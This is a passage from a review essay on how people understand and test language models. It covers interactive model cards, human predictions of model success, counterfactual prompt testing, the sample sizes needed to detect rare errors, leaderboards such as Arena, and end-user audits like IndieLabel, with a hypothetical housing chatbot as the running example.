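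In each hour-long session, the analysts first explored the standard card while thinking aloud. An interviewer then demonstrated the interactive card, and the analysts explored it too. At the end, they compared the two cards and answered questions about usability, usefulness for their work, safety and ethics.

The standard card caused more confusion than the researchers expected. Almost half the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did. Crisan and colleagues describe eight such cases:

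- Four people thought it sorted text in some general way, but could not say that its outputs were "positive" and "negative".
- Two thought that both DistilBERT and the version trained on film reviews were sentiment models, when only the second is.
- One mistook the SST-2 dataset for the model.
- One gave no answer.

Three others had the right answer but were unsure of it. Experience didn't reliably help, as the person who gave no answer was a data engineer listed as advanced and familiar with sentiment analysis. Readers struggled partly because they had to piece together information from two cards, one for DistilBERT and one for the classifier.

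They were much more positive about the interactive card.

| Response to the interactive card | Analysts, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Found it easier to read and understand than the standard card | 18 |
| Said, without prompting, that it would help them share information | 18 |
| Said the visual and interactive elements helped | 16 |
| Said being able to add examples helped | 15 |
| Would use it in their daily work | 15 |
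| Said the layout helped | 13 |
| Said the language helped | 6 |
| Found that it had too much information | 4 |

These figures come mostly from open conversation, so they don't include anyone who benefited from a feature but didn't mention it. Two more analysts said their use of the card at work would depend on the context.

The analysts expected to use the card in stages. They would glance at the overview to see whether a model might suit their purpose, and one said they would lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds. If it looked suitable, they would try some examples. With the standard card, testing the model on more than a single sentence meant running it with Python code. They would then show the card to managers or technical colleagues. One analyst imagined having six or seven cards open at once to rule out unsuitable models. Crisan and colleagues concluded that an interactive card should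 lead to further analysis, not replace it.

The features intended to raise ethical questions were less successful. Only four analysts thought these could stimulate discussion, and most preferred their own examples to the templates. One person asked how they would know which uses were "unintended", as the warning put it. Another had read "bias" in its technical machine learning sense, as unrelated to discrimination. Two analysts opposed adding more practical guidance on ethics and safety because they feared it would create a false sense of security. The Salesforce case suggests their fear was reasonable, since a reader could have checked all nine identity words, found nothing wrong and missed the errors on certain topics.

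### How much did interaction help?

Crisan and colleagues concluded that interaction helped people understand the model's behaviour better. Most of their evidence is self-reported understanding, and the way they ran the sessions probably favoured the interactive card.

Every analyst saw the standard card first, so they had already spent time on the same model when they reached the interactive card, and what they read there would have been easier to follow. They also received a demonstration of the interactive card but explored the standard one without help. They then told the team that had designed the interactive card which of the two they preferred. A separate group that saw only the interactive card, or saw it first, would have helped show how much these factors mattered.

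The researchers also did not test whether the analysts could predict how the model would label new sentences. Their closest measure of objective understanding was whether people could say what the model did, but they counted wrong answers only for the standard card. They say the interactive card helped people answer correctly, but they give no matching count for it.

Even if the interactive card did improve understanding, interaction may not have been the main reason. The prototype also had simpler wording, a better layout, and explanations that the standard card lacked. Crisan and colleagues acknowledge that analysts preferred the prototype "with or without interactivity", and that developers could add many of these features to an ordinary card. One clear sentence about the model's task might have prevented most of the eight misunderstandings. Bogucka and colleagues later used a redesigned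 card with no interactive tools and got better results than with a standard report.

Most respondents in Hugging Face's small study found this same prototype overwhelming. The two groups were different, and so were the ordinary cards they saw. Hugging Face's respondents had a clear one, for a model called distilgpt2, whereas many of the analysts could not understand theirs. An interactive card may therefore seem like a bigger improvement when the ordinary card is poor.

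The confusion over the standard card is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a comparison. People who used models at work read a real published card and could not say what the model was for. The prototype also let analysts who don't program test a model on their own data and see the scores, which they couldn't do before. How much they learn depends on whether they choose informative examples.

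### Later systems

Crisan and colleagues acknowledged that interactive cards take more work to build and to learn than text cards. Interactive cards also need maintenance. By May 2025, the public copy of the researchers' prototype on Hugging Face displayed only a "Build error" message, while a text card of the same age would still be readable.

This burden may be one reason later work on model cards has often kept to text. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes the 2022 study but uses a common format that more developers could adopt. Other researchers cite the study's results more confidently than the evidence allows. For example, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), which also concerns automatic documentation, interactive cards "were shown to better support user understanding of model behavior".

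Slices had a clearer influence on tools for people who build models. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 machine-learning practitioners and then built Zeno, which works with many types of data and models and draws on earlier tools such as Robustness Gym. Once someone who can program has connected a model, colleagues can create slices and view results without writing code. They can also turn a slice into a test and check whether the model passes it after each update. In one illustration, a user finds that a classifier of cats and dogs does worse on dogs with pointy ears, and sets a test that requires accuracy above 70 per cent on that slice.

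Cabrera and colleagues tried Zeno in four case studies with practitioners, who reproduced their earlier analyses and discovered new failures. Finding real faults is better evidence for the tool than stating a preference for it. But the practitioners were working on their own systems and had a good idea of where to look, which a tenant or a housing manager wouldn't have.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent system for generative models, which write text or produce other content. The system gathers about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and has separate views for researchers and policy readers. Readers can trace a headline score to its source and find, for example, that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on a mathematics test called MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a particular version of the test. Reuel and colleagues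 also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-test pairings, so readers had no second figure to compare it with.

Evaluation Cards lets readers regroup and check published scores, but it isn't a full interactive model card because they can't use it to run a model on their own examples. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about what they needed from such a system. The main results concern gaps in published evaluations rather than how well readers understand the models.

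None of this work tests whether an interactive card helps non-specialists understand a chatbot. Crisan and colleagues call their classifier a large language model, but it only chooses between two labels. They expected their guidelines to apply to other tasks, though some features of the prototype would need to change first. A reader can easily dispute the label "positive", and the card can count the result as an error. A chatbot's advice on a stained carpet might be correct about the law, misleading about the deadline and too sympathetic to the person asking, and a single "agree" or "disagree" button could not record all of that.

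## How well do people predict a language model from examples of its behaviour?

People who read sample answers on a model card or type in their own sentences see only a few of the model's answers and have to guess the rest. A tenant who sees the housing chatbot explain a deposit rule correctly may assume that it can also count the days to a deadline. The examples help only if such guesses are usually right. In experiments, people guess in fairly regular ways, often judging the model as they would a person, which can lead to wrong guesses.

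### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this habit the human generalization function. After a person sees a model get one question right or wrong, the function gives their estimate of how likely the model is to get a different question right. They write it as b(x | x′, f), where b is the person's belief, x is the new question, x′ is the question the person has already seen the model answer, and f is the model.

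Vafa and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific and gave each 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw an answer to the other question and could revise their estimate. For example, someone might start at 60 per cent for a question about metabolism, see the model fail a chemistry question, and drop to 45 per cent. The questions came from 79 standard test tasks for language models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

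In a pilot with random pairs, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those in later rounds. They ended up with 18,972 examples.

They then tested whether a program could predict if people would revise their estimates, given the two questions and whether the model got the first one right. The most accurate program was BERT, a small language model from 2018, after further training on the survey. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, it picked out the pair that did about 81 per cent of the time. A simple rule that used only whether the first answer was correct was right 60 per cent of the time.

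BERT also predicted that people were more likely to change their view of a model after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46 per cent and 32 per cent. If a model got a basic question about colour right, people were unlikely to change their view of how it would do on a hard chemistry question, but they were more likely to if it got the basic question wrong.

### How a more capable model can do worse

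Vafa and colleagues give an invented example of two models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. Suppose there are 100 questions in each subject. Users of the first model soon see its limits, give it only the arithmetic questions, and get 100 right answers out of 100. Users of the second model see it solve advanced problems, assume it can do all mathematics, and get 200 right answers out of 300. The second model can answer more of the questions, but a third of the answers its users get are wrong.

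In one case, Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly answered an economics question about how much of any extra income people spend or save. Participants who saw a correct answer to this question became more confident that the model could also work out ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)). This takes only school arithmetic (the brackets come to 3 and −6, so the answer is −3), but Llama-2 got it wrong.

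To illustrate with hypothetical percentages, suppose a user double-checks any answer they think has less than an 80 per cent chance of being right. Before seeing the economics answer, they give the model a 75 per cent chance of getting the sum right, so they would check it. Afterwards they give it 85 per cent, so they wouldn't. Seeing the economics answer has left the user worse off, even though that answer was correct.

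To see how common such errors were, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, then scored how well those beliefs matched each model's actual results. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the belief, each answer scores:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The weight α sets how much a wrong answer counts relative to a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent for α = 1 and 99 per cent for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

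| Confidence the user requires | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when errors had minor consequences and worst when they had very serious ones. A capable model gets more of the first questions right, so people expect more of it, including on questions it will get wrong.

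The reversal is small, however. At 99 per cent, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. People would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on the questions it failed, and Alpaca almost the same. These beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, and the score doesn't account for which questions users would have given the model.

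All eight models are long out of date. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that more capable models act more consistently, so their answers to one kind of question better predict their decisions on another. But a statistical model fitted to many responses made those predictions, and a person who has seen two or three replies may not do as well.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

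Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for errors like the one with Llama-2. They argue that people project human difficulty onto AI, meaning that they expect it to struggle where people struggle. They express this as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The parameter λ measures how far people judge the AI as they would a person, from 0 (only on its own terms) to 1 (entirely as they would a person). People also tend to assume a single level of ability, so when the AI solves a hard problem, they take it as a sign that it can solve easy ones too.

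Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent right, and its mistakes had almost no relation to how difficult the problems were for people. It failed roughly one in five of the easy problems and roughly one in five of the hard ones.

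The 911 online participants who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it, on average, about a 90 per cent chance of solving the easiest problems and 65 per cent for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. After seeing its answer to one problem, they changed their estimate for another by an amount that depended on the first problem's difficulty. For every ten points of extra difficulty, a correct answer raised the estimate by a further 1.6 points, and a wrong answer lowered it by 0.8 points less.

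More experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw whether each answer was right. Human solvers got 78 per cent of the grade-school problems right, against the AI's 66 per cent, but only 23 per cent of the high-school problems, against the AI's 66 per cent. The best plan was therefore to give the high-school problems to the AI and the grade-school problems to a person. For half the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo; for the other half, it was a plain "black box".

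| Final choice | "Morgan" | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| Used the AI only for the hard problems | 55% | 73% |

A human-like presentation may encourage people to rely on an AI where they shouldn't. In an earlier, larger sample, whose instructions did not label the problems by school level, people in the "black box" group were also less likely to use the AI for everything. But they were no more likely to make the best choice, so this benefit is less certain.

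Projection can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. Some parents saw errors a person could make, and others saw stranger ones. A chatbot asked which car seat to buy, for instance, might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless. Afterwards, 49 per cent of those who saw the more understandable errors chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the stranger ones.

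### Newer tests

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how trust carries over between tasks. Its 240 participants used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and the AI's accuracy differed between the three. Someone who rated the AI ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as probability theory prescribes, so a first impression from an unrelated task can last for some time. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

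A third experiment complicates the idea of projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people who saw failures on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and those who saw failures on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

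Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters whether a tool's errors match people's expectations and how clearly people can see the pattern in those errors. Calculators excel only at arithmetic, but people rely on them without hesitation because they know what to expect. The errors in the diagram experiment also followed a simple pattern, which may be why their oddness mattered so little. But the experiment measured bids rather than predictions, so people may still have misjudged which cases would succeed or fail.

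### When people can predict an algorithm

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can form a useful mental model of an algorithm, and so predict it, only if they can notice what it responds to, fit that into one idea, and apply the idea as the algorithm does.

| Condition | What it means | A social media feed that fails only this condition |
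|---|---|---|
| Available | The right idea comes readily to mind | Ranks posts by how much of their punctuation is commas |
| Compact | People can hold it as a single idea | Ranks by likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views |
| Aligned | People and the algorithm apply the idea the same way | Ranks by how caring a post is, using a program that often misjudges this |

They tested this with 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. The five that met all three conditions ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, writing quality or how factual the posts sounded. The 1,250 participants were native English speakers in the United States, recruited online, with about 50 for each algorithm.

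Each participant spent at least a minute studying a feed of posts that the algorithm ranked very high or very low, without being told how the algorithm worked. They then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback on ten practice pairs and none on the 30 test pairs. Guessing would get half the test pairs right. Afterwards, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers rated how accurate each description was.

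| Result | Algorithms that met all three conditions | Algorithms that failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, on average | 85% | 54% |
| Range | Lowest: 79.6% | Highest: 61.6% |
| Participants with a strong or complete match | 61% | Under 1% |

(The paper also puts the number of people behind the 61 per cent at 125, which would be nearer half if each of the five groups had about 50 members.)

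An algorithm's technical complexity made little difference to how well people predicted it. They could predict a neural network that scored toxicity but not a simple count of commas. The main obstacle was finding the right idea. People whose idea completely matched the algorithm predicted 97.5 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 55 per cent for those whose idea was completely wrong. Many people considered only the obvious explanations. Among those whose feed did not depend on likes, views or other engagement, 44 per cent thought it did. When practice questions contradicted their theories, more than 50 participants added further factors, often without saying how these combined, which made the theories harder to disprove.

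About 8 per cent of participants got at least 80 per cent of pairs right using an idea that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One person put shorter posts first and scored 87 per cent on the feed based on likes, retweets and views. This works only while shorter posts happen to rank higher, so people can predict well with a mental model that would fail on different posts.

The experiment is strong evidence that people can learn some complex algorithms from examples, but weaker evidence that these three conditions are exactly the right ones. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition, and they deliberately made some of the algorithms odd. In an earlier version, people predicted a feed based on likes divided by views better than the theory implied they could. The team traced this to accidental patterns in the posts and dropped that feed from the final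 study. The third condition also comes close to restating the result, since a person who applies an idea just as the algorithm does will predict it correctly. The test pairs came from opposite ends of the ranking, which made them easier than most real comparisons.

### Does a chatbot meet the conditions?

Popowski and colleagues tested feeds that each followed one fixed rule, whereas no single rule covers everything a chatbot does. Even "good at housing law" may be too broad a description to predict how a chatbot will do on a particular task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between tasks based on the same dataset, so success on one task was often a poor guide to success on another.

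Chatbots also often behave in ways people don't expect. Small changes in wording can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake, a problem that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) tries to describe mathematically. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that the generalisations that come naturally to people differ in kind from those that language models make. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cautions that human-like answers can lead even researchers to expect a model's performance to carry over to related tasks as a person's would.

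A single tendency is more likely to meet all three conditions. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a language model that decides whether a post is about politics, whose decisions most people could predict quite well. "It sides with whoever is asking" is also a compact idea, and the tenant could easily apply it to new questions. But it may not occur to them unless they compare a tenant's question with a landlord's. And if the chatbot takes sides only when a question has certain wording, the idea will still lead to wrong predictions.

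### Choosing which examples to show

Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's belief experiment each saw one result, and its effect depended on which result they saw, so the choice of examples matters as well as the number. If the housing service displayed ten correct answers to difficult legal questions, tenants might well conclude that the chatbot could handle easy ones, such as counting the days to a deadline. Displaying five of those answers, each next to an easier question that the chatbot got wrong, would take up the same space and show tenants that it can fail at easy questions too.

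Examples chosen at random would not reliably reveal a chatbot's mistakes. If the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten random examples will include no mistakes (0.9 to the power of ten). But a display full of hand-picked failures could put people off a useful tool. In the diagram experiment, people bid less when they saw more errors. A designer who picks examples to show a weakness should also say how often it occurs.

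Telling people the pattern instead of leaving them to find it can also help. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), people labelled reviews, birds and satellite images with an AI's help. Some also received short descriptions of how the AI behaved on particular groups of cases. The descriptions improved results for reviews and birds. With satellite images, people who had the descriptions started ahead but finished about level with people who had no AI. For the housing chatbot, a description might read "often miscounts deadlines that include a public holiday", next to two dates it got wrong and the share of such questions it fails.

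## What can people find out by testing a model on their own prompts?

Someone has to test the chatbot on deadlines that include a public holiday before anyone can report that it "often miscounts" them. Tenants can run this kind of test without code by typing in prompts and comparing the replies, and they may discover tendencies that no model card mentions. But a reliable test takes more replies than most people would think to collect, and people tend to choose prompts that fit what they already believe.

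### From one prompt to a set of prompts

The simplest test is a single prompt. A tenant might ask a chatbot how many days are left to challenge an eviction notice, then check the reply against a calendar. If the reply is wrong, the tenant knows that the chatbot can make this mistake, though not how often. A correct reply is less informative, because the chatbot might get the same question wrong on the next try.

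A counterfactual edit lets people compare a model's predictions before and after they change the text. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) give an example with a classifier of film reviews. The model correctly labelled all 56 test sentences containing the word "not", but it might have done so by treating "not" as a sign of a bad review. To check, they edited the negative sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." When they removed "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they kept "not" but replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive. The second edit is more useful because a model that simply counted "not" as negative would probably have got it wrong.

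Testers can learn from an edit without knowing the right answer, as long as they know whether the answer should change. The rules on deposits don't depend on a tenant's name, so if a new name reliably changes the advice, something is wrong. Other edits are harder to interpret. Replacing "tenant" with "landlord" may rightly change the advice on what to do next, but it shouldn't change the description of what the law allows.

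A tester can use a template to repeat an edit across many prompts. The template is a sentence with a gap, such as "My name is ___ and my landlord has kept my deposit", which the tester fills with one name after another. Tenney and colleagues used a ready-made set of such sentences to test a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions someone by occupation, such as a technician, and another person, such as a customer. For occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, when the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83 per cent of the time for male pronouns but 37.5 per cent for female ones.

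Templates quickly produce a lot of replies to read, since five questions with eight names, each tried ten times, make 400. Names can also suggest age or social class as well as ethnicity, so a difference in replies to two names doesn't show which of these the chatbot is responding to. Using several names for each group makes the result easier to interpret.

### Early tools

Google researchers built two of the best-known tools for tests like these. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that shows a model's test examples as dots on a screen. In one demonstration, two models predict from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user can select a person for whom the predictions differ, change that person's capital gains and run both models again. The program can also find the most similar person in the data who received the opposite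 prediction.

The Language Interpretability Tool, which followed in 2020, offers similar functions for text. Users can edit a sentence, have the software generate variants by swapping words, and compare two models or two sentences side by side. They can also save a group of sentences as a slice and see the model's score on it.

Wexler and colleagues originally hoped their tool would reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users needed a trained model and a dataset, so it attracted people with some experience of machine learning, such as computer science students and data scientists. The Language Interpretability Tool also requires a little code to load a model. Chatbots have largely removed this obstacle, since anyone can type in a prompt, but their answers are harder to judge.

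### Why chatbots are harder to test than classifiers

Readers of Crisan and colleagues' interactive card could mark a label as wrong. But a chatbot's replies have no single right wording and vary from one try to the next, so the tester has to decide which differences matter. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was called Joe and the dog Fido, and the researcher wasn't sure whether to call the stories similar.

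Random variation also makes it hard to tell whether an edit had any effect. Reif and colleagues cite earlier research in which people revising a prompt often stopped after it worked once, or abandoned a promising prompt after one failure.

The tenant could make the same mistake. Suppose they send the carpet question ten times as a tenant and ten times as a landlord. The chatbot favours returning the deposit in six replies to the tenant and four to the landlord, which looks like a bias towards whoever is asking. But even if the chance of that answer were 50 per cent for both versions, a gap of at least two replies would appear in about half of such tests. With 100 tries of each version, a split of 60 to 40 would be much stronger evidence, because a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

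### How many tries does it take to find a rare behaviour?

Suppose the chatbot gives a wrong date in 2 per cent of its replies to a particular deadline question. Someone who asks the question once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no error. If the replies are independent, someone who asks it ten times still has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of seeing none.

If a behaviour appears in a share p of replies, the chance of never seeing it in n tries is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, n must be greater than log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p).

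| Share of replies with the behaviour | Chance that ten tries miss it | Tries needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

For rare behaviours, the number of tries needed is roughly three divided by the share, or 150 tries for 2 per cent. Even at that rate, about 20 tenants a month will get the wrong date if the housing service's chatbot receives 1,000 such questions.

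The formula works only if one try doesn't affect the next. A chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones, so the tenant should start a new conversation each time and turn off any memory feature. The result also applies only to the prompt tested. After 150 correct replies to one deadline question, the tenant has good evidence that errors on that question are rare, but the error rate could be higher with another date or different wording.

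Collecting this many replies by hand is tedious. Reif and colleagues interviewed one researcher who had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times in ChatGPT to look for unusual behaviour. Someone then has to read all the replies and notice what is wrong with them.

### Displaying many replies at once

Reif and her colleagues built a program called GROVE to make large sets of replies easier to take in. The user enters a prompt and chooses how many replies to generate. GROVE splits each reply into words, links them in order, and merges words from different replies if they match or have a similar meaning in context. The resulting graph looks like a railway map. Each reply is a line running from left to right, common words are large stations where many lines meet, and unusual wording branches off. For the prompt "name a Greek god or goddess", the lines converge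 on Zeus.

Reif and colleagues tested the graph against a plain scrolling list in three experiments with people recruited online. Participants acted as game designers working on prompts for descriptions of monsters and places. Each person used both displays, with different text in each.

| Task | Participants included in the comparison | More accurate display | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
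| Judge which of two sets of replies is more varied | 36 of 47 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about 20 replies to one prompt | 26 of 44 | List | 6 points |
| Answer questions comparing 20 replies to each of two prompts | 40 of 40 | List | 10 points |

(Those left out of the comparison ran out of time on one of the displays.)

The graph helped people judge overall variety, while the list was better for details, such as which name appeared most often. In all three experiments, participants thought the graph was better for understanding the range of replies, even though in two of them they answered more questions correctly with the list.

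The result on variety depends on how the researchers defined the right answer. They counted a set as more varied if they had generated it at a higher temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. The two temperatures differed by only 0.1, so the sets in some pairs may have been about equally varied.

For the tenant, details probably matter more than variety. A wrong date in one reply out of 20 might appear on the graph as a thin side branch, but the tenant would still have to read it and know it was wrong. The graph also becomes unreadable when replies are long and very different, as advice about a deposit might be. About 80 per cent of participants liked the idea of combining the graph with a list. GROVE offers this combination, but the experiments didn't test it.

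### Choosing which prompts count

Someone choosing between two chatbots can send both the same prompt and compare the replies. LMArena, a website renamed Arena in January 2026, collects such comparisons from the public. A visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two models, and votes for the better one, a tie, or "both bad". The site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard.

The overall ranking depends on what visitors ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. About 30 per cent of the prompts were about programming and software development. More than 1,000 were only greetings, such as "hi there", yet voters picked a winner in 79 per cent of these cases. In another 205, visitors asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry".

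Votes also reflect what people like, which may not be what is correct. Jung and colleagues used two language models to mark answers to mathematical questions and kept the cases where both models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74 per cent of the time. When both were right, voters picked a winner in 56 per cent of cases, possibly because they preferred one style of explanation. A tenant comparing two replies about a deposit could prefer the one with the worse legal advice.

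Jung and colleagues then built a leaderboard whose users choose which prompts count toward the ranking. They sorted the prompts into 400 narrow topics, grouped under 53 categories and eight broad headings. A user selects relevant categories, removes subcategories that don't apply and gives extra weight to the most important ones. The ranking updates immediately, and the user can open sample prompts to see what a category contains.

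The weight given to each type of prompt can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on programming and 50 per cent on everyday questions, while model B wins 55 and 60 per cent. A leads by 66 to 56 if programming has 80 per cent of the weight, but B leads by 59.5 to 52 if programming has 10 per cent. The real data contain similar reversals. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

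All ten people who tried the new leaderboard had developed or evaluated AI models at work or had comparable academic experience, for an average of 5.5 years. They included AI engineers, a data analyst in credit assessment, a security consultant and a university lecturer. In 45-minute sessions, they each chose the best of ten models for a particular use, such as a tutoring chatbot.

Some participants changed their opinions of the models. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they had selected. Another ignored a model's 100 per cent win rate in one category because it came from too few votes. Someone unfamiliar with sample size might have chosen that model.

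The study didn't test whether participants made better choices than they would have with the ordinary ranking. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose categories to suit narrow goals or their organisation's biases. Although users choose which prompts count, the prompts and votes still come from other people, so the tenant could give more weight to legal questions but couldn't add one about a stained carpet.

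### What ordinary users find when they audit a system

An audit is a systematic search for a system's failures. Companies involve users in audits partly to find problems that their own teams miss, according to practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). People in a group that a system treats badly may notice problems its developers would not think to look for.

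Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel to help people without technical training carry out such an audit. They tried it on Perspective, the system for scoring toxic comments that Mitchell and colleagues had used for one of their example cards. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".
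2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a personal model that predicts how the user would rate a much larger set of comments. It does this by combining the user's ratings with those in Perspective's own training data.
3. The user picks a topic or defines one with a list of words. A chart shows where Perspective's scores differ from the user's predicted ratings.
4. The user reads some of these comments, selects examples and writes a report for the developer.

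An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Without the predictions, a user would have to label thousands of comments to audit the system on the same scale. The predictions can be wrong, so users need to read the examples and check that they disagree with Perspective themselves.

Seventeen people without technical backgrounds tried IndieLabel. They found problems that experts had already identified, as well as others that had received little attention. Perspective often missed veiled forms of hate that reinforce stigma, for example, and was too quick to flag slurs that the groups they once targeted now use for themselves. Participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. More testing can't settle a disagreement like this, so the developer has to decide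 which standard to apply. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public version of the tool on Hugging Face.

IndieLabel works because Perspective gives every comment a score, which the software can compare with a person's rating. Generative models need a different approach. Deng and colleagues (2025) developed WeAudit, in which users look at worked examples, see what other users have tried and discuss what they find. Students used it to audit image generators in a several-week field study. The results may not apply fully to chatbots, because a person can scan a row of pictures much faster than a set of long replies.

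The students found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Industry practitioners who looked at the students' reports thought they were actionable and were interested in using such reports in their own evaluations. To be useful to a developer, a report on a chatbot would need at least the exact prompts, the replies, the number of tries and an explanation of why the result is harmful.

### Do people only test what they already believe?

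People who choose their own prompts may use them to confirm their existing opinions. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the positive test strategy, in which people test an idea on cases where they expect it to hold. For example, a tenant who suspects that the chatbot favours tenants might send it five tenants' questions and get five sympathetic replies. The chatbot might give those replies because it favours tenants, because it sides with whoever is asking, or because it is right about the law. A landlord's question could help to separate the first two explanations, and a question where the law is clearly against the tenant would help to test the third.

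Despite their training, professional software testers also tend to run more tests that confirm a program works as expected than tests that could expose its failures, according to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017). When they find a fault, they often keep searching nearby and miss different kinds of fault elsewhere.

Suggested prompts can help people test a model more widely. In *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023), people thought of more things to test, and more varied ones, when they used a tool that suggested related concepts. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that AI-suggested prompts helped 71 students discover more failures and explore more widely, but some students stuck too closely to the suggestions. Having people write a few prompts of their own before they see any suggestions could limit this. For the housing chatbot, the suggestions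 could then cover what tenants are likely to leave out, such as landlords' questions and deadlines that include a public holiday.

Pooling results from many users helps cover individual blind spots, because different people start with different suspicions. It also makes rare errors easier to find. If 15 tenants each send the same deadline question ten times, they have 150 tries between them, and the chance that all of them miss an error that appears in 2 per cent of answers falls to about 5 per cent.

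But a collection of reports can't show how common a failure is, because people usually report only the bad replies. Twenty reports of wrong deadlines could come from 50 conversations or from 50,000. To estimate the rate, the housing service would also need to record the tests in which nothing went wrong.

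## Does interaction improve understanding, or only confidence?

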